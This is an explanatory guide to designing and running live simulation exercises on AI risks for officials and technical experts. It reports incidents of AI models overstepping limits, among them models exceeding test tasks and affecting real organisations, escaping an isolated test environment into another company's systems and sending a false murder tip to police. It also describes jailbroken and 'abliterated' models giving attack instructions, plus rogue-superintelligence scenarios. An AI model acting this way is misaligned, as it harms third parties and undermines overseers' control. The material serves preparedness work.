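# Live simulation exercises of AI risks for policymakers and technical experts

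## What a live simulation of an AI risk is and when it is useful

In a live simulation of an AI risk, people in assigned roles respond in real time to an invented event involving artificial intelligence. Governments, research institutes and AI companies run these exercises so officials and technical experts can practise decisions most of them have never had to make.

Suppose that officials from a finance ministry, a cybersecurity agency and the prime minister's office learn that payments have stopped at three large banks. The attackers seem to be using a commercial AI model to find flaws in the banks' software and write code that exploits them. An engineer from the company that built the model explains that it can carry the attack from one network to the next without human direction. The company could switch the model off for everyone, but it cannot yet tell the attackers' accounts from those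 of ordinary customers, which include hospitals. The officials have fifteen minutes to decide whether to request a shutdown, order one or wait, and nobody in the room is sure that the government has the power to order one.

The scenario is the invented course of events. A facilitator runs the session, leads the discussion and takes the group through the scenario in turns. Each turn is a round of briefing, discussion and decision, after which the situation changes. During play the facilitator may hand over an inject, a piece of new information such as the news that a fourth bank has gone down. Adjudication means deciding the results of participants' actions, such as whether the shutdown stops the attack, and it can rest on a person's judgement, written rules or dice. In the debrief afterwards, participants go over what they did and why. The organisers may then write an after-action report,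 which records the exercise, its findings and its recommendations. An agency may use the report to correct its playbook, the prepared plan for who does what in a given kind of incident.

The engineer would answer differently if the attackers were using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run or change it. No company could then switch it off. The worst case that morning would be a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system.

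### Kinds of exercise

Practitioners use terms loosely and have no shared definition even of "wargame", as *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) acknowledges. It quotes the US military's definition, which covers any representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, apply the word to everything from a small seminar to a contest between teams lasting several days, and note that the subject need not be war. Because usage varies this much, it is more useful to ask what the participants in an exercise do.

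In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss and decide what to do without operating real systems. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, defines a basic and a more advanced form in its *Exercise Descriptions* for exercise planners. In the basic form, the situation stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced form, pre-scripted messages change the situation during play, as in the bank attack above.

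A strategy game adds separate teams with their own aims, and rules that determine how one team's move affects the others. One team might play the attackers, another the AI company and a third a foreign government, each choosing its move without knowing what the others have chosen. An operational drill uses real procedures and sometimes real equipment. For example, the company's night shift might revoke a set of test accounts and call the cybersecurity agency on the number printed in the playbook, which would show whether the number is correct. FEMA uses "drill" only for a test of one function in one organisation, and has other names for larger exercises in which many agencies take part and may send people and equipment to a site.

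Tabletop exercises, strategy games and drills are all live simulations. A written scenario is not, because it has no players and the author has already decided what everyone does. Written scenarios can still be good planning tools, and the best-known example is the oil company Shell, which used them to handle the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

Software can now also play every part. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which language models act as the players and moderator. They used it to run HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident and then random injects. A game may take a small group of people twenty minutes or more, but the software finished in under a minute. They also ran an invented border crisis 20 times for each of three pairings of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times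 when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw frequencies, but 60 runs would be impractical with ministers, and the repetition shows how much the outcome depends on who is in charge.

The software cannot prepare an official by itself. Hogan and Brennen say the main benefit of including human players is that the players learn, and note that a game without them is strictly not a wargame. *Wargames as Data* (2023) adds that games capture human decisions that modelling leaves out. A policymaker can also work with the software. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) argues that simulations serve policy best when they help users explore a problem and see it differently, and less well when users ask them for answers.

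### The gap between developers and officials

The bank example is difficult because developers know most about what a model can do, while officials hold the legal powers. Each group also has to guess what the other knows and can do, and may guess wrong. An official may think a company can recall an AI model the way a carmaker recalls a car. An engineer may think a minister can close a payment network, when that power belongs to a central bank that has had no contact with the engineer's company.

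Most of the direct evidence for this gap comes from people who run AI games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions and concludes that governments will keep catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but had less sense of this for the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI lab. These are the informed impressions of facilitators who designed the game they were running, not measurements. They do fit what the policy scholar Edward Parson saw in climate policy, where knowledge is typically spread unevenly among the parties and some of them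 exploit that (*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, 1996).

Parson argued for a live exercise over a briefing because the standard ways of advising governments are weakest on this kind of question. A formal model can only address questions that its builders thought to include. An expert panel could discuss how a particular government or company would react, but panels that report to political bodies tend to avoid such speculation because it is likely to offend somebody in the room. A live exercise gives officials and experts a task that neither group can finish alone. SAPEA's podcast episode *Piotr Magnuszewski and Nicole Arbour on games at the science policy interface* starts from the same idea, that policymakers need to see how a complex system responds to their decisions, and scientists need to see how much besides the evidence a policymaker has to weigh.

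The goal is shared understanding, meaning that officials and technical experts have compatible and accurate pictures of a risk, and each group knows what the other knows and can do. Accuracy is the hardest part to achieve, because participants can leave an exercise agreeing about something false.

### Which problems suit role-play

Live exercises take up busy people's time, so not every problem deserves one. Avin and colleagues take three conditions for choosing suitable problems from Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They take two more from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: the problem involves large changes, and the decision-makers are in conflict.

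The bank attack meets the interaction test because the success of a shutdown depends on whether the attackers have a second model in reserve, whether the banks stay offline and whether a neighbouring country objects because its hospitals use the same service. Many AI problems would not meet this test. If a company discovers that its model gives bad medical advice and can fix the fault alone, it needs engineers, and a simulation involving a health minister would teach participants little.

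The scenario also meets the condition that the options are unclear, at least for now. The officials do not know whether they may order a shutdown, and nobody may think of a partial measure, such as blocking certain kinds of request, until the engineer mentions it. But once an agency has a tested playbook for an incident, the options are known and a drill is a better use of the day. Many organisations would also be involved, since any serious attack on the banks would draw in regulators, cloud providers, police and foreign counterparts, each with its own routines.

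Armstrong included large changes as a condition because experts predict badly when events lie outside their experience. An AI model that spreads an attack across a country's banks would qualify, but a slightly better chatbot would not. For the conflict condition, the conflict among the defenders may be more instructive than their conflict with the attackers. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, counts parties who share an objective but disagree about strategy. The ministry and the company both want the attack to end, but the ministry wants payments running by noon and the company wants to keep its hospitals online. An accident with no attacker could therefore also meet the conflict condition.

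A large AI incident therefore satisfies all five conditions, but the combined list hides a tension between its two sources over the number of parties. Parson wanted many organisations, while Armstrong found that role-play predicts best when only two parties interact. Across five real situations, role-players were right in 56 percent of 143 predictions, compared with 16 percent of 172 for experts who judged without any such aid. In Armstrong's example with many parties, role-play had no such advantage. Washington and Lee University has staged mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. Over the period for which opinion polls also existed, the conventions and the polls were each right 8 times out of 12.

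An AI incident is more like the convention than a dispute between a union and an employer. Armstrong also cautioned that researchers who study past events may pick surprising ones, which experts predict badly, and advised running about ten sessions before relying on a forecast. The 56 percent figure is therefore a poor reason to treat the outcome of an AI exercise as a prediction.

Parson held that such exercises can offer insight but cannot predict outcomes or test hypotheses, and he worried that their vividness makes people too confident in the lessons. One of his examples of insight comes from a Cold War exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. A military planner realised that Tehran held ten times more usable jet fuel than anyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, an acceptable substitute. The Hoover Institution, which keeps an open archive of wargames, similarly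 says that games can show how and why an outcome came about but do not forecast it.

### Teaching and evidence

Organisers still have to decide what they want from the exercise. In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels, a game researcher at RAND, a US policy research organisation, divided policy games into four kinds. Hogan and Brennen explain that the kinds differ by whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on it is at an early or a mature stage. The questions in the table apply the four kinds to the bank attack.

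| | Understanding the problem | Addressing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | System exploration draws out experts' mental models of a problem. How might the attack spread beyond the banks? | Innovation looks for options outside current practice. What could a government do short of a full shutdown? |
| Mature research | Alternative conditions compares decisions in different circumstances. Do officials choose differently if the model is open-weight? | Evaluation judges decisions against a standard. Did the agency act as its playbook requires? |

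*Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks guide for decision-makers, says that a wargame built around a broad question tends to give its sponsor topics for further study, while one built around a focused question tends to produce specific hypotheses.

All four kinds exist to produce evidence, so somebody must record the decisions in a form that others can analyse, and a fair comparison needs sessions that differ in only one respect. In a game built to teach, if a group is about to miss the central dilemma, a good teacher steers it back or stops to explain how the model works. This helps the players, but the session can no longer show what they would have done unaided.

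Teaching games can teach the wrong thing. Bartels, writing about military education, recommends open role-play for experienced people from different specialities, who can exchange a lot of knowledge and quickly come to trust each other. But the instructor cannot check everything they tell one another, and play can strongly reinforce a mistaken belief. Parson raised a more basic doubt in a 1996 book chapter, quoted by the blog A Horse of Peas (2007). Anyone who designs a game to teach decision-makers the essence of a policy problem must already have the essence right, and must be sure that the decision-makers do not understand the practical obstacles better than the designer does. That is a lot to assume about AI, because specialists disagree about what is coming. This is a good reason to let participants challenge the scenario itself in the debrief.

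Many exercises try both to teach and to produce evidence. Parson thought some mixture was unavoidable because participants are both fellow inquirers and objects of study, unlike in a seminar, where they only inquire, or a psychology experiment, where they are only studied. The mixture can work as long as the organisers know which purpose takes priority when the two conflict.

### A short history

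Serious role-play began in the military, where Prussian officers developed wargames from the late eighteenth century to teach strategy without casualties. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College used long series of games to work out tactics that later dominated the Pacific campaign. Bartels stresses that these ideas came from years of repeated play with changing set-ups, not from any single game. In the 1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game", one mathematical and the other an open-ended political discussion. The second is an ancestor of today's crisis exercises. Senior American officers later used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail, as it did when the president chose one. By the 1990s, Parson and others were applying the method to environmental policy.

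Simulation exercises came late to AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, first tried a role-play about AI strategy in July 2017, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Their free-form exercise grew into Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about an AI race. Between 2024 and 2026 the practice spread to governments and companies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rehearsed AI incidents with industry, and RAND put senior officials through simulated crisis meetings. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were gaming out the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), they think the most likely such event is a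 cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet, and they are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them.

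## Writing the scenario

The easiest way to write a scenario such as the attack on three banks is to start with the decision the organisers want people to practise. The designer then settles what the AI can do, when the story takes place and what participants will not know, before writing the injects and planning a second turn. No standard method exists. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It published its procedure as a record of what it had done and warned that the approach might not suit other projects.

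### Six choices, in order

In the bank attack scenario, the government has to decide whether to request a shutdown, order one or wait. Someone in the room should have the power to make that decision, or the group should be able to discover during the session that nobody does. A designer who starts from an event such as "AI attacks the financial system", rather than from a decision, will probably get an hour of intelligent commentary and no decision. Designers can also easily write a crisis that no official has power over. If the attackers' model has already copied itself to computers in forty countries and nobody can find the copies, the finance ministry has nothing to decide. Starting the story a day earlier, when all the copies are in one data centre, gives officials a decision to make.

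The next step is to define what the AI can do. "Very powerful AI" is a useless description because everybody will picture something different. CFG tied each of its main assumptions to a definition that somebody could check. For instance, it defined automated AI research as AI agents able to make the whole research process at least three times faster. For the banks, the designer might write that the model can get from one bank's network into another's without human direction, takes about six hours each time, and cannot touch a machine that has no network connection. The limits matter as much as the powers because participants will use them to look for solutions. If the model then does something impossible, such as wiping an unplugged backup, the engineer may object and the group will spend its fifteen minutes arguing about the scenario. It is worse if the engineer politely says nothing and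 the officials go home believing that such an attack is possible.

The assumptions also have to be possible together. CFG started with 25 factors, reduced them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. Its researchers then looked at pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, they rejected an AI arms race without automated research because they thought governments would not treat AI as such an urgent security matter without the fast progress that automation brings. A scenario about one incident needs only a small version of this check. For instance, a company that cannot tell the attackers' accounts from a hospital's is unlikely to know from the same records which country the attackers are in.

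The scenario's date determines the level of technology, which laws are in force, and who holds office. If the scenario is set ten years from now, officials can avoid the problem by inventing a new law or agency. Setting it next month limits them to the powers they already have, which an exercise about decisions usually requires.

The designer then decides what to hide and from whom. The engineer may know that the company can block certain kinds of request, for example, while the officials find out only if they ask. The facilitator's notes should include even the facts hidden from everyone, such as whether the attackers have a second model in reserve, so that everyone who asks gets the same answer. Hiding too little reveals which choice the organisers want. If the opening briefing mentions that every hospital has a backup service, participants have no reason to keep the model running. To check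 for this, the designer can ask two colleagues beforehand to argue for different options, and rewrite the scenario if either has nothing to say.

Each inject should make at least one option better or worse. News that a fourth bank has gone down makes waiting more harmful, and news that the hospitals have found another supplier makes a shutdown less harmful. A report that the prime minister is furious does neither. Designers can easily keep adding bad news of this sort, which makes the session more exciting without changing the decision.

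The second turn takes away something that the group relied on in the first. Most groups facing the bank attack will rely on the company to turn off its model, so the attackers might switch to an open-weight model, which no company can turn off. Groups sometimes make unexpected choices, so it helps to prepare a different second turn for each likely choice. The loss also needs a cause that participants could have asked about earlier. If the company's off switch fails without explanation, they will reasonably conclude that the organisers had decided they should lose.

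### Thirty futures and a day in Ottawa

These steps are for organisers who already know which kind of incident they want to rehearse. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on the earlier question of which AI futures a government should prepare for. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes how the organisers built the scenarios and how participants reacted.

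Work on the scenario began with three uncertainties. AI progress up to 2030 could follow any of five paths, from a complete stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the resulting systems reliably. The most advanced AI might belong to many developers, to two close rivals or to one. Together, these possibilities make 30 combinations.

The organisers cut these to five main scenarios, mostly by favouring extreme cases, which they considered harder and more neglected. They left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people at all mental work, because they expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people, to follow almost immediately. They kept ASI that people can control, although they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

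| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely more capable than before, but more reliable and in use everywhere. | Wider use alone would transform national security. |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks, and a sudden leap may or may not be close. | People would lose skills they had handed to machines. Governments need incident reporting like aviation's. |
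| Hypercompetition | Companies or states control two or more rival superintelligences. | Governments would try to nationalise the companies. Rival states could misjudge who was ahead and strike first. |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence. | Whoever was losing might start a nuclear war. |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls the superintelligence. | Events would move faster than decision-makers could. |

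The Hyperpower scenario produced the most instructive result for designers. Participants discussed two versions with the same technology, one with the United States in control and one with China. In the American version, they argued at length over whether a superintelligence would solve the world's problems or whether those problems persist for lack of political will. They named no benefits of Chinese control, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some participants defended the difference by saying that the United States is Canada's ally. They may be right about that, but naming the country shifted much of the discussion from AI to China.

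Rogue ASI shows what happens when officials have no power over the crisis. According to the scenario's text, it is probably too late to stop such a system once it can outthink humanity. Participants suggested negotiating with it, or destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, which they acknowledged would cause mass starvation. Their more usable ideas, such as international agreements and research on control, were for the years beforehand. A live simulation could start at an earlier point that Cass-Beggs and da Mota also discuss, when a government might still contain the system by isolating its data centre or shutting down large parts of the internet. Officials could then practise deciding who may order these measures and how much evidence they would want first.

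The Ottawa groups did not get that kind of practice, because their proposals could not change the scenarios they discussed. The day was closer to a structured seminar than to the bank exercise, but it did bring the two professions together. Several participants said they had never before seen such different people discuss the subject, and one remarked that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". Another asked which objective milestones governments should be measuring.

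### Checking the story against measurements

Those measurements now exist for some scenarios. A designer can underline each technical claim in a draft, look for the closest observation or measurement, and check how its conditions differ from those in the scenario. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a good place to start. But the evidence on cyberattacks has changed a great deal since the 2026 edition came out in February.

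In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, without human help and without AISI having planted a way in.

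The bank attack depends on this ability. At the start of 2026 a careful designer would have marked it as an extrapolation. By the end of the year tests had measured it, but only under certain conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The designer therefore has to explain how the attackers got past a commercial model's safeguards and what the banks' security staff were doing at the time, and anything left unexplained is still speculation.

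The evidence on loss of control has advanced less. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction on data. Government agencies ran some of the sites, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case, an AISI test with internet access in which a Claude model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

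Scenario writers can therefore describe an AI agent that oversteps its instructions and interferes with a stranger's computer without guessing about the technology. The Rogue ASI scenario still requires guesswork, because these incidents show models exceeding their instructions during particular tasks, which is very different from outwitting every government on Earth. Such a scenario can still be worth discussing, but participants should know that it is based on argument rather than measurement.

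Measurements also go out of date, which affects the choice of date for the scenario. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. Over a year, the first rate makes the tasks almost three times as long, and the second almost six times. A designer who relied on the November figure for an exercise one year later would have underestimated the length by a factor of about two, even if progress had only matched the February estimate.

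The designer needs the same care when writing a second turn with an open-weight model. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag held, an open-weight model able to break into the better protected of AISI's two networks would arrive in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps, so the designer should treat the date as a guess.

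### A false tip in two turns

Real incidents make good material, but many end harmlessly. The designer should then change only as many facts as it takes to force someone to make a decision.

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (O'Mara, 2026) reported that the tip was flagged as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026).

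The exercise is set next month in an invented city, so everyone has the same powers as today. The tip has got past the spam filter and named a man, and detectives have already interviewed him. The players are a police chief, a prosecutor, the city's head of technology and an engineer from the AI company. They must decide whether the police should keep using tips from the website while they work out which ones are false. At nine in the morning, the company telephones to report one false tip and offers to share its records. The facilitator's notes give the real number of false tips as 31, but the players don't know this.

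| When | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, after ten minutes | The company has searched its records again and found eleven more false tips, sent to police in four cities. | Should the police warn the other cities and the public now, or wait for a complete list? |
| Turn 1, after twenty-five minutes | The interviewed man's lawyer asks whether a machine wrote the tip about him. The company wants its test records kept confidential. | Should the prosecutor answer today, before settling with the company what has to stay secret? |
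| Turn 2, the next morning | False tips are still arriving, although the company has stopped its tests. In an anonymous post, somebody boasts of sending them with an open-weight model after reading about the case. | Should the police close the website, or keep it open and find staff to check every tip? |

The first inject has a real precedent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three break-ins into real systems. The search had missed some records, and a fourth incident emerged later. A police chief who has played this turn might ask a company how it searched before accepting that it has found every incident.

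Someone may also ask whether the model thought the police website was part of a test. The engineer can honestly answer that the company does not know. After the AISI incident, researchers were also unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026).

In the first turn, the group will probably ask the company to stop testing and to use its records to separate false tips from genuine ones. Both requests are realistic. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its cybersecurity tests. The second turn makes both requests useless, because the new sender is not the company's customer and the company has no record of what he sends. The switch requires no major technical advance,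 since filling in a web form is far easier than breaking into a network.

The police chief's briefing should also include the fact that genuine tips from the website helped to solve two murders last year. Without it, closing the site would have no downside, and the last decision would be obvious.

### Whether vivid scenarios mislead

After a morning spent on the wrongly suspected man and his lawyer, participants may come to expect a flood of machine-written tips. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario needs five independent events, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3 percent. Yet people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Parson's worry about vividness therefore applies to writing the scenario as well as playing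 it.

How designers choose scenarios can add to the problem. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, saying it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Both choices make sense for planning, but someone who sees only the finished scenarios may use the share of disasters among them to roughly estimate how likely disasters are, which neither group intended.

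The designers reply that they write scenarios to prepare people, not to forecast. CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive". Cass-Beggs and da Mota invite readers to ask "What if they occurred?" and add that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan if there were even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years.

That is a good reason to hold the exercise, but governments still need forecasts. The 5 percent is a probability, and a government with a limited budget would rightly do less about a danger with a 0.05 percent chance. How much the probability matters depends on what the exercise leads people to do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which help only in particular ones. Better incident reporting is worth having even if the scenario never happens. One participant in Ottawa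 compared such measures to wheelchair ramps, which also turned out to help people with prams. Citizen defence brigades against a rogue superintelligence are much harder to justify without some idea of how likely such a superintelligence is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota nevertheless suggest that it may be necessary to start on both kinds at once, because they consider the cost modest compared with the stakes. For the more drastic bets, whether that is true depends on probabilities that a scenario cannot supply.

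Dismissing a scenario because it sounds far-fetched is risky. An official's sense that a story is implausible is weak evidence against it, since even the people who build the tests can be badly surprised. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the better protected network that the OpenAI models broke into, and that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

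Organisers therefore have reason to be open about how they put the scenario together, but they need not make it dull. They can tell participants which parts have already happened, which somebody has measured and which are made up. They can also ask everyone for a private estimate of the scenario's likelihood before the briefing and again after the debrief. If the estimates jump although nobody has presented new evidence, the story itself probably caused the change.

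## Who takes part and how technical knowledge reaches the decision

Even with the engineer at the bank exercise, the officials may not hear about the option of blocking only certain kinds of request, because groups mostly talk about what everyone already knows. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) summarises research on groups that can reach the best decision only by combining facts that different members hold. These groups were eight times less likely to reach that decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

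Organisers therefore need to choose the right people and plan how technical facts will reach whoever decides. The bank attack exercise needs at least an official who might sign an order, a lawyer who can say whether the order would be valid, somebody from a bank, and an engineer who has worked on the model. A company lobbyist would be a poor substitute for the engineer.

### Four ways to bring in technical knowledge

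An expert can brief the officials and answer their questions, or play a role among them. Organisers can also put several experts in a separate team that answers requests during play, or demonstrate a real AI system. The table lists what participants are likely to learn from each method, based on how the methods work rather than on an experiment comparing them.

| | What officials learn | What experts learn |
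|---|---|---|
| Briefing with questions | The basic facts, as one expert sees them | Which explanations confuse officials, but little about how officials decide |
| Expert in a role | How a technical person would approach the decision | How law, politics and lack of time limit officials |
| Separate technical team | How to ask a question that engineers can answer, and how long the answer takes | Which facts officials want first, and which they never ask for |
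| Live demonstration | What a system does in one particular case | What worries or impresses officials |

A briefing can fail because officials trust it too much. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, explain that people defer to a partner who learned about a subject first, spent longest on it or dealt with it most recently. Officials have all these reasons to defer to an engineer from the company that built the model. But the company may not know what its own model has done. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI apparently did not know until Hugging Face described the incident publicly about a week later. An official who had asked OpenAI's experts during that week would probably have heard that nothing was wrong.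 Inviting a second expert from outside the company helps, as does asking both experts how they would find out if they were mistaken.

Jargon is harder to catch, since people often don't notice that they have misunderstood. Engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated test environment, while financial regulators use it for a scheme that lets firms try out new products under relaxed rules. If an engineer says that the model got out of its sandbox, a finance ministry official may think it has breached a licence. The facilitator can ask an official to repeat the main point in their own words before the group decides anything.

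When an expert plays a role, the other players cannot always tell fact from acting. Suppose an engineer plays a company's chief executive and says that a partial block is impossible. That may be true, or the chief executive may be bluffing. A simple remedy is to give the engineer a card to hold up when speaking as an engineer.

The expert may also end up setting policy. Officials under pressure will ask the engineer what to do, and the engineer may tell them to shut the model down. That answer includes a technical judgement that a shutdown would stop the attack and a political judgement that stopping it is worth cutting off the hospitals that use the model. The engineer has no special authority on the political judgement. A facilitator can ask the engineer to describe the likely effects of each option and how confident they are about them, and leave the choice to the officials.

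Putting the technical experts in a separate room makes it harder for them to take over, because they answer only what the officials ask. The officials might write, "Can you block the attackers without cutting off the hospitals?" The technical team then waits as long as a real answer would take before replying. But the officials cannot ask about an option they have not thought of. If nobody mentions a partial block, the team cannot suggest one, even if that is the most useful fact it has. Organisers can address this by letting the team volunteer one fact per turn. They should also stop the team from presenting the facilitator's notes as established facts, because real engineers would often be guessing.

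### Demonstrations to legislators

A live demonstration lets officials see what a system does instead of relying on an expert's account, but they can still take the demonstration as proof of more than it shows.

On 22 April 2026, researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security showed members of the House of Representatives AI models without their usual safeguards. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, reports that members could use the models themselves behind closed doors. The researchers also showed how two models had responded when asked to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. An ordinary model refused, while an "abliterated" one, whose mechanism for refusing requests had been disabled, gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member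 of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

The session showed that some models will answer such questions, but not whether the instructions would work or whether a kidnapper would learn more from them than from a search engine. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models had even answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. A confident answer could easily be useless, and most politicians would not be able to tell. The organisers also withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

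At an earlier event, on 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to regulate AI, brought teams from 14 universities to exhibit in a House office building. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried the exhibits. According to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), they tested tools that "designed new viruses, created audio deepfakes, and misrepresented drone deployments". The group later wrote on its events page that visitors could see how AI can "design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones, and control humanoid robots". The two descriptions may cover different exhibits. If they cover the same ones, the later version is a large exaggeration, because it turns designing viruses into designing weapons and misrepresenting where drones are into taking control of them.

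One of the teams came from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, and its exhibit was about AI-generated telephone calls that could flood emergency lines or congressional offices. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes a plan for visitors to hear recorded calls to businesses that had volunteered and, "when feasible", a live call. Such calls are good evidence that AI can hold a phone conversation, but weak evidence that thousands of calls at once would overwhelm an emergency service, because that depends on the phone network and on how operators respond. MAIA also recommended compulsory watermarks in synthetic voices, but the exhibit could not show that watermarks would help, and a criminal could choose software that leaves them out.

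Presenters can guard against this by writing down in advance, in one sentence, what the demonstration will establish. They can also report how many attempts failed, and enter the same request into a search engine so that the audience can compare the results.

### Playing one's own job or somebody else's

Organisers also have to decide who plays which role. When people play their own jobs, the exercise tests procedures. CISA did this in its second AI exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Suppose the AI company's duty officer says she would ring the cybersecurity agency, and the agency's representative replies that nobody answers that number at night. People playing unfamiliar roles would almost certainly miss that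 fault.

Playing someone else's role teaches people the constraints of that job. An official who plays the company's chief executive has to decide whether to cut off hospitals at the request of a government that may have no power to order it. Psychologists call this cross-training and have tested it on small teams. In *The impact of cross training and workload on team functioning* (1998), 40 three-person teams worked on a simulated radar task, and members who had rotated through each other's positions knew more about each other's jobs. *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996) reports better teamwork, communication and performance among cross-trained students. Doing the job seems to matter, since UC San Diego's annotated reading list *Cross training* describes an experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which full cross-training significantly improved people's knowledge of their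 teammates' work, while a purely conceptual version offered little benefit.

These experiments support using role-play rather than a lecture to teach how AI companies work, but they used tasks that a student can learn in hours, and learning to run an AI company takes far longer. An official without help will probably base the role of chief executive on news stories, and may leave more confident in a distorted picture of the job. Someone from a real company can sit beside the official and object when the portrayal is unrealistic. Participants can also begin in their own jobs and swap roles for a single turn, which keeps most of the session useful for checking procedures.

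Some participants practise decisions that in reality belong to another branch of government. In July 2026, members of the House weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In a real crisis, most of those decisions would fall to the president and federal agencies. Legislators who have tried to make them may write better laws about who can order which responses, although this is only a hope.

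### Two exercises with mixed roles

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran a simulation alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school in Washington. The symposium brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the session. Participants first learned about IST's research on AI misuse, system failures and cybersecurity. They then played American bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, including China.

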